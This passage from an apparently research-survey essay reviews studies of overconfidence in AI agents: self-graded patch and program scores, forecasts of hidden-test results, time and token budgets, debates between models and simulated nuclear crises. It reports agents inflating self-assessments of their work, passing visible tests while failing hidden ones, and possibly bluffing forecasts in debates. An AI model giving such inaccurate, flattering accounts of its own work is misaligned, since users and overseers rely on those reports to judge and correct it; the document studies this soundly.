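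Adversarial review can find real bugs. In one task, a search identifier was missing from results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and an ordinary reviewer found this one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Adversarial review can also miss bugs. For a repair to a login service, the estimate was 92% after an ordinary review and still 85% after an adversarial one, but that patch failed too.

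Most patches failed, so lowering every estimate equally would also have improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell on working and broken patches. A reviewer that finds real bugs should lower its estimate more for the broken ones. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so the improvement came from lowering all estimates by about the same amount. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, worked much better. Applied to the ordinary estimates, it reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01.

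Gemini's and Claude's estimates seem to have become somewhat more informative. Gemini's fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. But neither difference was statistically significant, so a larger test might not confirm either. The bug-finding prompt does have one practical advantage over Platt scaling, since it doesn't need a record of past tasks with known results.

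Agreement between models was not a reliable guide either, because their unanimous predictions were usually wrong. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. After adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

Taking the lower of a model's two estimates, one from before the work and one from after, improved calibration compared with an ordinary review, as one would expect when most patches fail. Taking the higher made overconfidence worse but gave the best AUROC for GPT and Claude, 0.68 and 0.65, though this result could be luck because so few patches succeeded.

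Models might also be lenient towards their own code. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks, but not by enough to justify 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouring their own work cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence.

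### Agents that mark their own work

A repair either passes its tests or doesn't, but on tasks that allow partial success, an agent can estimate its score. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) mainly studied whether agents can predict and control how long they work, but they also examined how well the agents thought they had done. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access. The score is the share of hidden tests the new program passes.

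Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score from 0 to 100 for their own work before stopping. Both models' scores were about 20 points too high on average and had little relation to the results. Both often printed about 80 even when the program did much worse.

In a second test, the researchers asked the agent "How well did you do?" after it had finished. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, and on several runs gave itself a score in the mid-90s when its real score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

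Opus 5 may not be modest in general. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left hardly any room to overrate them. When asked to rebuild PHP, a programming language, both models judged that the work had gone poorly but still gave themselves about 70, while the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5 therefore underrated its good work and greatly overrated a failure, as the hard–easy effect would predict, though PHP is only one case. The question also didn't define the score as the share of hidden tests passed, so a model that took it as a general mark for quality could reasonably give 86 to excellent work.

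### Passing the tests one can see

Agents usually judge their work by testing it, so their estimates can only be as good as their tests. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks, including speeding up a database, reconstructing machine parts from drawings and designing an electric aircraft. Agents had 4 to 18 hours for each task and made eight attempts. They could test their work on the cases provided, but the final score came from hidden ones. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best currently attainable. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6.

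After each run, the same model read the task instructions and a log of the run, then forecast the score on the hidden cases. The prompt pointed out the contrast between provided and hidden cases and asked for the main risk. Even so, all fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The errors ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. Beam was also the second-weakest model in the benchmark, with an average score of 3.3, so a small error was not a sign of good engineering.

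On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both provided and hidden cases, the agents' finished work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. The agents expected a difference of only 5.5 points. Underestimating this difference accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points by which they were overconfident. The rest came from overestimating their scores on the provided cases. Even on the 14 tasks where agents predicted those scores closely, they expected a difference of 7 points, but the actual difference was 20.

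Gemini 4 Argon's attempts at the drawing task show how such a difference arises. Its best program reconstructed two example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it gave a flange the wrong outline, scoring 0.14 out of 1, and replaced a bracket's leaning upright with a short, straight block, scoring 0. In software, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

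In about half the runs, the agents mentioned a risk that their work wouldn't carry over to new cases, but their forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the rest. The risk was especially clear in two tasks, which required models that would work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions. On those tasks, the agents expected to score 15 to 18 points lower on the hidden cases, but scored 67 to 70 points lower.

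The forecasts are useful for deciding which attempt to submit, but not for judging whether it is ready to use. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight captured 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Choosing by the score on the provided cases captured 50%.

The selection problem described earlier applies here too. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged at least two-thirds of the way from the starting score to the top. This favours tasks with difficulties that agents overlook, so 21 points is probably a larger overestimate than a user should expect on ordinary engineering work. Selection less easily explains why the models overestimated at all, because all fourteen did so and the researchers had used only four of them to select tasks. Several of the fourteen were Claude models newer than Opus 5,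 so recent Claude models do not consistently underrate their own work.

### Ranges that miss the result

Cole and colleagues also asked for a range that should contain the hidden score 80% of the time. The score was within the range in 55% of runs, below it in 44% and above it in only about 1%, so the main problem was overestimation. Overprecision alone, where ranges are centred correctly but too narrow, would have produced misses on both sides.

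Ranges did much worse in *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary version of a benchmark for computer architecture, which is the design of processors, memory and other hardware. It has 20 challenges, such as choosing a policy for what a processor keeps in its fast memory, and a simulator measures how well each design performs. In the hardest setting, the agent could not use the simulator. It had to finish its design, write its own program to predict performance, then state the result it expected and a range before the simulator ran.

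| | Predictions given | Result within range | Median error | Predictions too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 of 20 | 15% | 93% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 20 | 22% | 81% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 20 | 0% | 96% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 20 | 12% | 99% | 100% |

Overall, about seven of the 62 ranges contained the result. The typical error was nearly as large as the quantity being predicted, and some errors were far larger. In one challenge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's prediction for a combined measure of energy use and delay was 2,300 times too low. The agents could have given very wide ranges when they didn't know how a design would perform, but their ranges were seldom wide enough.

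An agent can underestimate its own design and still wrongly expect it to win. In a memory challenge, GPT-5.5 predicted that its design would move 41.8 gigabytes per second and the standard design 38.6. The simulator measured 62.9 for its design and 72.5 for the standard one. GPT-5.5 had underestimated both, but the standard design by more. This resembles overplacement, with a rival design in place of a rival person, and it mattered because the goal was to beat the standard design. Of the 80 attempts in which the agent had no simulator to use, 56 produced a valid design. In 19 of those 56, the agent had predicted an improvement but the simulator measured a loss.

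The agents' prediction programs also ranked alternatives poorly. Wang and colleagues compared the programs' rankings with the simulator's on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). GPT-5.5 wrote working programs for 18 of the 20 challenges, but its median score was 0.20.

The results come from one run per challenge, and predicting hardware performance without a simulator is difficult for anyone. Although the agents couldn't tell in advance how good a design was, they could improve it by testing it repeatedly, and all four then matched or beat the standard designs on average.

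### Persisting with a weak idea

Measurements help only if the agent acts on them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 the starting materials of five published AI research papers, with the papers' own methods removed. The agent had to invent a method that beat the existing ones. It could run the official scoring program at any time. It succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average. Progress levelled off after about nine hours.

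Garikaparthi and colleagues list "overconfidence in weak hypotheses" among the agent's recurring failures, along with impatience and poor time management. They based this judgement on the agent's behaviour and did not ask it for a probability, so its overconfidence cannot be expressed as a gap in percentage points. However, an agent that dropped every unpromising idea early might lose some of its rare successes. In its one successful run, the agent beat the method in the original paper, which had earned a spotlight at a leading conference.

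OWE-Bench contains clearer examples of agents trusting a solution for too long. In a task on filling gaps left by clouds in satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 trained a neural network and kept it even after it did worse on a new region, which is what the hidden cases would test. On a database task, the same model stopped about an hour early because it expected little further gain, though it hadn't tried its solution on larger, unfamiliar workloads.

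Telling agents to check their work more carefully did not solve this. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished solutions to two of the tasks and gave new runs of the same models one more hour to improve each one. One version of the instructions asked only for an improvement. The other also told the agent to compare every change with the existing solution on the provided cases, and to keep the original if no change did better. Agents with the second version resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the first, but their average hidden scores were nearly identical. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the score on the provided cases stayed the same or rose, so the agent could not tell from the checks that anything was wrong.

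## Estimates of the time and budget a task will need

An agent that correctly expects to succeed can still misjudge the time, money or tokens it will need. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers charge for them. Someone who delegates a job needs these forecasts to set a deadline or a spending limit, and usually has to pay even if the agent fails. Most of agents' forecasts of running time are too high, while most of their forecasts of token use are too low, and therefore optimistic.

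### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their prediction. They had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

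Although the forecasts were biased, students who expected to take longer usually did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

When Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, they mostly imagined how the work would go and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken. They no longer underestimated the time when the researchers told them to relate their past experience to the prediction. People who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it.

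### Forecasts of running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to training a small language model. They then had the agents do each task in a separate session with no time limit. Most forecasts were too high, the reverse of the planning fallacy.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
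|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Slope β | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The average ratio is a geometric mean, so forecasts of double and half the actual running time cancel out. In the typical miss, both count as errors by a factor of two. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove much of their error, but dividing Fable's by 1.3 would hardly help, because most of its error comes from individual forecasts that are far too high or far too low.

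The slope comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and running times:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(running time) + ε

Here ε is the error left over on each task. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and α measures a steady bias. An agent whose forecasts are always three times too long has a β of 1 and an α of log 3. If β is 0, the forecasts do not grow with the length of the task. With a β of 0.2, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only about 1.6 times as long. As with stated confidence, a user can correct a steady bias but not forecasts that barely vary.

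An earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows why the average alone can mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs and print a time estimate as their first line of output. Both usually estimated around an hour and a half, and their estimates rose only slightly with the actual time (slopes of 0.24 and 0.19). GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Opus forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, but it looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to take about as long as its usual estimate. On runs under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

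The slopes near 1 in the main experiment may not mean that newer agents have overcome this. The earlier study covered one kind of task, while the main experiment's 222 tasks were so varied that an agent could get a fairly high slope just by knowing that an exam question takes less time than building a program. In another preliminary study, Opus 5's and Sol's forecasts were no more accurate after they read a program's documentation or tried it out, and Sol's forecasts became longer.

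Agents can sometimes work for a set time even if they could not have predicted how long a task would take. When the researchers told Astra how long to work, its running time typically differed from the request by a factor of only 1.18. Astra could check a clock while working, and it sometimes appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up.

### Forecasts of token use

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each. In separate sessions, the same agents forecast how many tokens each repair would take. They could explore the project and run its tests, but not make the repair. All eight models tended to underestimate. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, about half the figure for the students' theses. Some of the error was unavoidable, because an agent's token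 use varied between attempts at the same task, and the highest was typically about twice the lowest.

The forecasts were especially low for input tokens, the text a model reads. An agent works in rounds, and in each one the model reads the whole conversation again. If each of n rounds adds c tokens, then

Total input = c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2

If an agent rereads all the earlier text in each round, thirty rounds that add 2,000 tokens each produce 60,000 tokens of new text but 930,000 tokens of input. Sixty rounds produce 3.66 million tokens of input, almost four times as many. An agent that expects half as many rounds as it needs will therefore underestimate its input by about three-quarters. But rereading cannot fully explain the agents' underestimates, because they also underestimated their output, which they write only once.

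The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Without the example, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 followed the instructions, and both underestimated by even more.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the forecast as on the repair.

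### How much budget is left

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for forecasts throughout a task. They recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own run up to a certain point and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or report that it could no longer finish within the budget. They repeated this after every round except the last, or at a sample of points in long software repairs. The forecasts were separate from the work, so they used none of the budget.

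The models worked in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required web-style searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business. The warehouse had budgets for money, storage and simulated weeks, and the others had token budgets. In all 20 pairings of model and environment, the estimated ranges were too low more often than too high, so agents were optimistic about other resources as well as tokens.

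Lin and colleagues report that weaker models were more optimistic. Qwen3-235B fits this pattern, since it had the lowest success rate in all three environments that measured success and was among the most optimistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits it less well, because it was also among the most optimistic but completed as many software repairs as Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two best-calibrated models. Better performance did not guarantee better forecasts either. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% of the search questions and Sonnet 71%, but Opus's ranges contained the true remaining budget 23% of the time and Sonnet's 37%.

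Part of the optimism may come from the prompts, which stated the budget and told the model to answer "impossible" if it could not finish within that budget. A model that followed these instructions could not forecast a total above the limit, so for any run that went over, it could only give an underestimate or answer "impossible". But the forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected had no such limit and were also too low.

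After using 60% of the budget in failing runs, models still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish. This figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on repairs that every model failed than on repairs that every model solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens.

Overconfidence about success can therefore lead to optimism about cost:

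Expected cost = p × cost of a success + (1 − p) × cost of a failure

Suppose an agent uses two million tokens when it succeeds at a task and four million when it fails. If it estimates its chance of success at 80%, it will predict an average of 2.4 million tokens. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, it will use an average of 3.2 million, so its forecast is a quarter too low even though its token counts for success and failure are exactly right.

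Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings could be smaller on ordinary work, because they were among the largest in the warehouse, where the researchers had deliberately made half the targets unreachable. They were close to zero on the short search tasks. Many failed runs also gave no warning, including 107 of Opus's 169.

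Training improved the warnings more than the ranges. On the box-pushing puzzle, a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test cases were possible and half impossible, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The model started below that, so part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. After further training, only 47% of its estimated ranges contained the true figure.

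### Why time and token forecasts err in opposite directions

The timing of the forecast does not explain the difference. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues asked for a single number before the first action, and those forecasts were usually too low as well. The forecasts in the software-repair study also came before the work began.

The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference either, because GPT-5 made both errors. It underestimated the tokens it would use on software repairs, but overestimated its time on 68 short writing, coding and reasoning tasks in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026). Its median forecast for those tasks was 6.1 times the actual duration. It also overestimated the time for six jobs that involved tools, by factors of about 6 to 26. But those jobs took around a minute each, so the two studies differ in the length of the work as well as in what the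 agent had to forecast.

The two errors are compatible. If writing text takes up most of the running time, then time is roughly the number of tokens written divided by the speed of writing, and

Forecast time / actual time = (forecast tokens / actual tokens) × (actual speed / assumed speed)

An agent that writes twice as many tokens as it expects, but writes them six times faster than it assumes, will overestimate the time it needs by a factor of three. Its speed depends on the hardware and how busy that hardware is, and neither appears in the prompt.

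Agents may base their time estimates on how long the work takes people rather than on how many tokens they will write. Garikaparthi found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at the highest, because longer runs came closer to its forecasts. Two small models run on the researcher's own hardware usually underestimated their time. One of them, Qwen3-8B, underestimated by more when it reasoned before answering, because its forecasts did not allow for the extra text. The forecasts of both GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B therefore responded too little to how much the model would write.

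The agents do, however, give different forecasts for themselves and for people. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would take, Fable 5's forecasts were about four times longer than those for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Both models predicted that they would be much faster than a person on long tasks but no faster on short ones. They may therefore start from a human time and adjust it too little, especially for short tasks. This fits the study's finding that their forecasts were closer to their actual running times on longer tasks.

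None of these experiments can show whether agents assume the wrong speed or adjust a human estimate too little. One test would be to run the same model at several speeds, since its time forecasts should change only if it takes its speed into account. Asking for forecasts of both minutes and tokens on the same tasks would also show whether the opposite errors occur together.

Running times may also fall short of the forecasts because agents stop too soon. Agents forecast how long a task will take to complete, but the timer stops when they decide they have finished. An agent that overrates its work, as Sol did when rebuilding programs, may stop before the job is done. In that study, Sol usually stopped after about half an hour and passed 82% of the tests on average, while Opus 5 typically worked for an hour and a half and passed 97%. But when the researchers asked agents to work about sixteen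 times longer on the same task, the score rose on only about a quarter of tasks, so stopping early probably explains only some of the overestimates.

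## Expectations of winning in debates, war games and board games

Overconfidence is easier to detect when an agent competes against an opponent. If each contest has two contestants and exactly one winner, half of all contestants win, however difficult the contest is, so their estimated chances of winning should average 50%.

### Why the average should be 50%

Suppose that A and B play many games without draws, and each privately states its own chance of winning before every game. If A is calibrated, its average forecast equals the share of games it wins, and the same goes for B. Those shares add up to 100%, so

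Average forecast of A + average forecast of B = 100%

A strong player can be right to expect to win 80% of its games, but then its opponent should expect to win 20%.

If there are no draws, two calibrated players' average estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 100%, even if A has studied B's past games and B knows nothing about A. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) starts from the general rule that two calibrated forecasts of the same event have the same average, whatever information each forecaster has. If A gives itself an 80% chance on average, B must also give A 80% on average, and therefore give itself 20%.

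Half the contestants in a two-sided contest win, however hard it is, so contests avoid the selection problem that affects benchmarks. Researchers can tell that contestants are overconfident as a group if their average expected chance of winning is above 50%, without knowing who won. The average doesn't show whether a particular contestant is overconfident. One whose own average is above 50% may just be better than its opponents, unless they are known to be equally strong.

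### Debates between language models

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue over six policy motions in 60 debates. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The two sides wrote their openings at the same time, so each gave its first rating before seeing an opposing argument. In later rounds, a model could read every speech except its opponent's from the current round.

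Prasad and Nguyen then ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced an identical copy of itself. In all three, they told each model in the prompt that its opponent was equally capable. In one set they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they let each side see the other's numbers.

| Average stated chance of winning | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates ending with both sides at 75% or more |
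|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies shown each other's numbers | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

When different models debated, the overconfidence gap was 23 points after the opening speeches and 33 points at the end.

Copies told that their odds were 50% opened with an average bet of exactly 50, which suggests that the models mostly treated the number as a probability. This was in doubt because the prompt called the number a bet and told models to think of it in dollars, and a large bet doesn't require high confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of winning at even odds gains on average from every dollar staked, and might reasonably stake all 100.

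Debates between copies test individual models better, because no model can be stronger than its own copy. After the opening speech, nine of the ten models put their chance of winning above 50% on average. The highest average was 76.7%, for a small DeepSeek model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 56.3%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged only 43.3%. Each figure comes from only 12 debate positions, so small differences between models mean little. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, reasoning models or models with better benchmark scores were less overconfident.

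Telling the models the odds corrected their estimates at first, but this doesn't show that they could judge their own chances, since they could have repeated the number in the prompt. After one exchange of speeches, their average estimate had already risen by almost six points.

Showing each copy the other's forecast made almost no difference, although a model should doubt its own forecast when an identical opponent also expects to win. The models might have been bluffing, so Prasad and Nguyen compared the forecasts with the private explanations that accompanied them. Where an explanation contained its own estimate, it did not match the stated forecast in 20.4% of cases when forecasts were public and 17.6% when they were private. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that some models adjusted their public forecasts strategically, but a difference of about three percentage points is weak evidence.

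### Why confidence rose during the debates

A debater should update its forecast as it learns from each speech, but a calibrated debater cannot expect in advance that its forecast will rise. If it expected to be at 83% by the end, it should already be at 83%. Burdzy and Pitman note that calibrated forecasts based on accumulating information form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its current value. Some debaters' forecasts should therefore rise and others' fall, with no change on average. What the debaters learned cannot explain the average rise of ten points when different models debated.

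The timing of the questions may have contributed to the high forecasts. Each model gave its forecast just after writing a speech and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round. A model that did not allow for the missing speech would think it was ahead. This explains the high initial forecasts better than their later rise, because the imbalance was greatest at the start, when a model had seen one speech of its own and none of its opponent's. By the end, it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's.

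The models may have been rating their own speeches with little regard to the opponent's ability. In another experiment, Prasad and Nguyen told models that they faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again an identical copy. Their average confidence in winning after the opening speech was 63.9%, almost the same as when the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. It should have been lower if the models were comparing themselves with their opponents. The warning did reduce the later rise in confidence, from 11.1 points to 6.7.

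A fluent model may overestimate its chance of winning a debate because it can easily write a convincing speech but doesn't account for its opponent being able to do the same. Moore and Healy's students similarly ranked themselves too high on easy quizzes.

Asking models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise further, to three points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), but the final average was still 20 points too high.

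*CRAwDAD* (2025) found similar resistance to criticism when two models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answer did not lower their confidence in it, and those persuaded to change their answer usually became much more confident. The 50% rule does not apply here because the models rated their confidence that an answer was correct, and both can be right. Some increase in confidence is also reasonable when a second model agrees. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

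Prasad and Nguyen compare the models with American college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average in a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep. Models gave almost the same average against their own copies and a higher one against other models. The students' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening estimates of models debating other models. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that people adjust more to the circumstances, but the wider spread could also come from poor guesses. The students' 65% also shows overconfidence only if the sample contained about as many winners as losers.

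The models in these debates date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Some models from late 2026 underrate their own work, so the gap of 23 to 33 points may not apply to current models.

### Can both sides be confident?

In 37 of the 60 debates between different models, both sides ended by putting their own chance of winning at 75% or more. Two card players with good hands can both be right to feel confident given the cards they can see, even though one of them will lose. Prasad and Nguyen call the debate result "a logical impossibility", which is too strong for a single debate for the same reason.

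There is still a limit to how often this can happen, and it follows from an inequality that Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, use to bound how often two calibrated experts can disagree sharply. For 60 debates, the argument goes like this:

1. Call a forecast of 75% or more "confident". If the debaters are calibrated, at least three-quarters of confident forecasts come true.
2. Sixty debates have only 60 winners, so there can be at most 80 confident forecasts.
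3. At most a quarter of those 80 forecasts, or 20, can be wrong.
4. Whenever both sides are confident, one of them is wrong. This can therefore happen in at most 20 debates, or one in three.

For any threshold c above 50%, the same steps give

Largest share of contests with both sides at c or more = (1 − c) / c

At 90%, for example, the limit is one contest in nine. These limits hold over the long run, so a calibrated pair could exceed them slightly by luck in a short series.

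Calibrated players can reach the limit of one in three. Suppose A and B play twelve card games. In four games A has a hopeless hand and B has a strong one, and in another four the reverse is true. In the last four both have strong hands, and each wins two. A player with a hopeless hand knows it will lose and gives itself a 0% chance. Neither player can see the other's cards, so each says 75% whenever its own hand is strong. Each player has a strong hand in eight games and wins six of them, so its 75% forecasts are calibrated. Both players say 75% in four of the twelve games, or one in three, and each player's forecasts average 50% over all twelve.

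Both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more in 37 debates between different models, far above the limit of 20. The counts for identical copies were close to the limit, at 21 debates with private estimates and 20 with public ones. These counts alone would not prove that the copies were overconfident, but their average estimates of about 75% do. Debaters also have much less private information than card players, because by the end each has read all but one of its opponent's speeches, so even 20 cases out of 60 would be surprising.

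The average forecast is the more dependable evidence because nobody knows for certain who won. Prasad and Nguyen used a jury of AI models, whose members disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Without reliable results, one cannot use AUROC to measure whether more confident debaters won more often. The jury also favoured the side opposing the motion, which won about 70% of the time. This cannot explain the high forecasts, because a debater who knew about it should forecast a 70% chance of winning when opposing and 30% when proposing, which averages 50%.

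### Overconfidence and the decision to attack

Historians and political scientists have often blamed wars on leaders who were too sure of winning. In *Overconfidence in wargames*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) tested this idea with people who played the leaders of rival countries. Before playing, participants tended to overestimate how they would rank against the other players, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. The researchers did not control how confident the players were, so another trait, such as competitiveness, might have caused both the high expectations and the attacks.

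A simple calculation shows why expectations should matter, and why an attack alone does not reveal them. Let W be the value of winning a war, L the value of losing it and H the value of holding back. A leader who wants the best average result should attack if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

p > (H − L) / (W − L)

If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and holding back 60, a leader should attack only with a better than 60% chance of winning. A leader who has a 50% chance but believes it is 70% will attack by mistake. But if holding back is worth only 10, attacking makes sense even with a 15% chance. A leader may attack because of overconfidence, because peace looks bad or because defeat does not look much worse than peace. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to ask leaders how likely they think they are to win.

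In an equivalent experiment with language models, researchers would ask each model to estimate its chance of winning before play, then test whether the more confident models attacked more. No one seems to have published such an experiment, although models have played several war games.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

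The models forecast their opponent's next move, so the forecasts show whether a model expected too little aggression, but not how likely it thought it was to win. In the table, a positive bias means opponents acted more aggressively than forecast. The win–loss records exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
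| Bias (actual minus forecast) | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 expected more restraint from its opponents than they showed, Gemini expected less, and Claude was about right on average. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three models, but that figure averages only the forecasts that were too low, so it would be positive for any forecaster who guessed too low even once.

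The size of the errors depends heavily on the scoring. Going from the pre-crisis position to all-out conventional war covers 100 points, as does going from a threat against major cities to a final warning before a strategic strike. A few misjudged nuclear moves can therefore outweigh many misjudged conventional ones.

Optimism about an opponent's restraint did not seem to encourage attacks. GPT-5.2 was the most optimistic model in this sense, yet in games without a deadline it was the most restrained, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Gemini expected more aggression than it met and was often aggressive itself. A model can have reason to stay peaceful if it expects its opponent to do the same, or to strike first if it expects an attack. With only three models, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it illustrates why optimism about an opponent's restraint should be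 distinguished from optimism about winning.

When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six of eight games. On the last turn of one game, it was behind and used a nuclear weapon, explaining that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In the formula above, H was then equal to L, so any chance of winning was enough to justify the attack, and GPT-5.2 did not have to be confident.

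The game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but the scenario descriptions included repeated warnings that backing down would be disastrous.

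Claude came closest to showing overconfidence about the result. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game, it held a territorial lead of 3.98, with 5 needed for outright victory, and described itself as "close to total victory". It forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won immediately. Claude assessed its position reasonably and noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's restraint, but its forecast did not allow enough for this. One such loss cannot show that Claude was overconfident in general, since a player with a 90% chance of winning still loses one game in ten.

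### Accidents built into the game

Accidental escalation occurred in 86% of the games, but this is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because Payne programmed the accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation replaced it with an action one to three steps higher with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The games contained at least 13 such actions on average. With a 10% risk each time, 13 actions give a 75% chance of at least one accident, so a figure near 86% is unsurprising.

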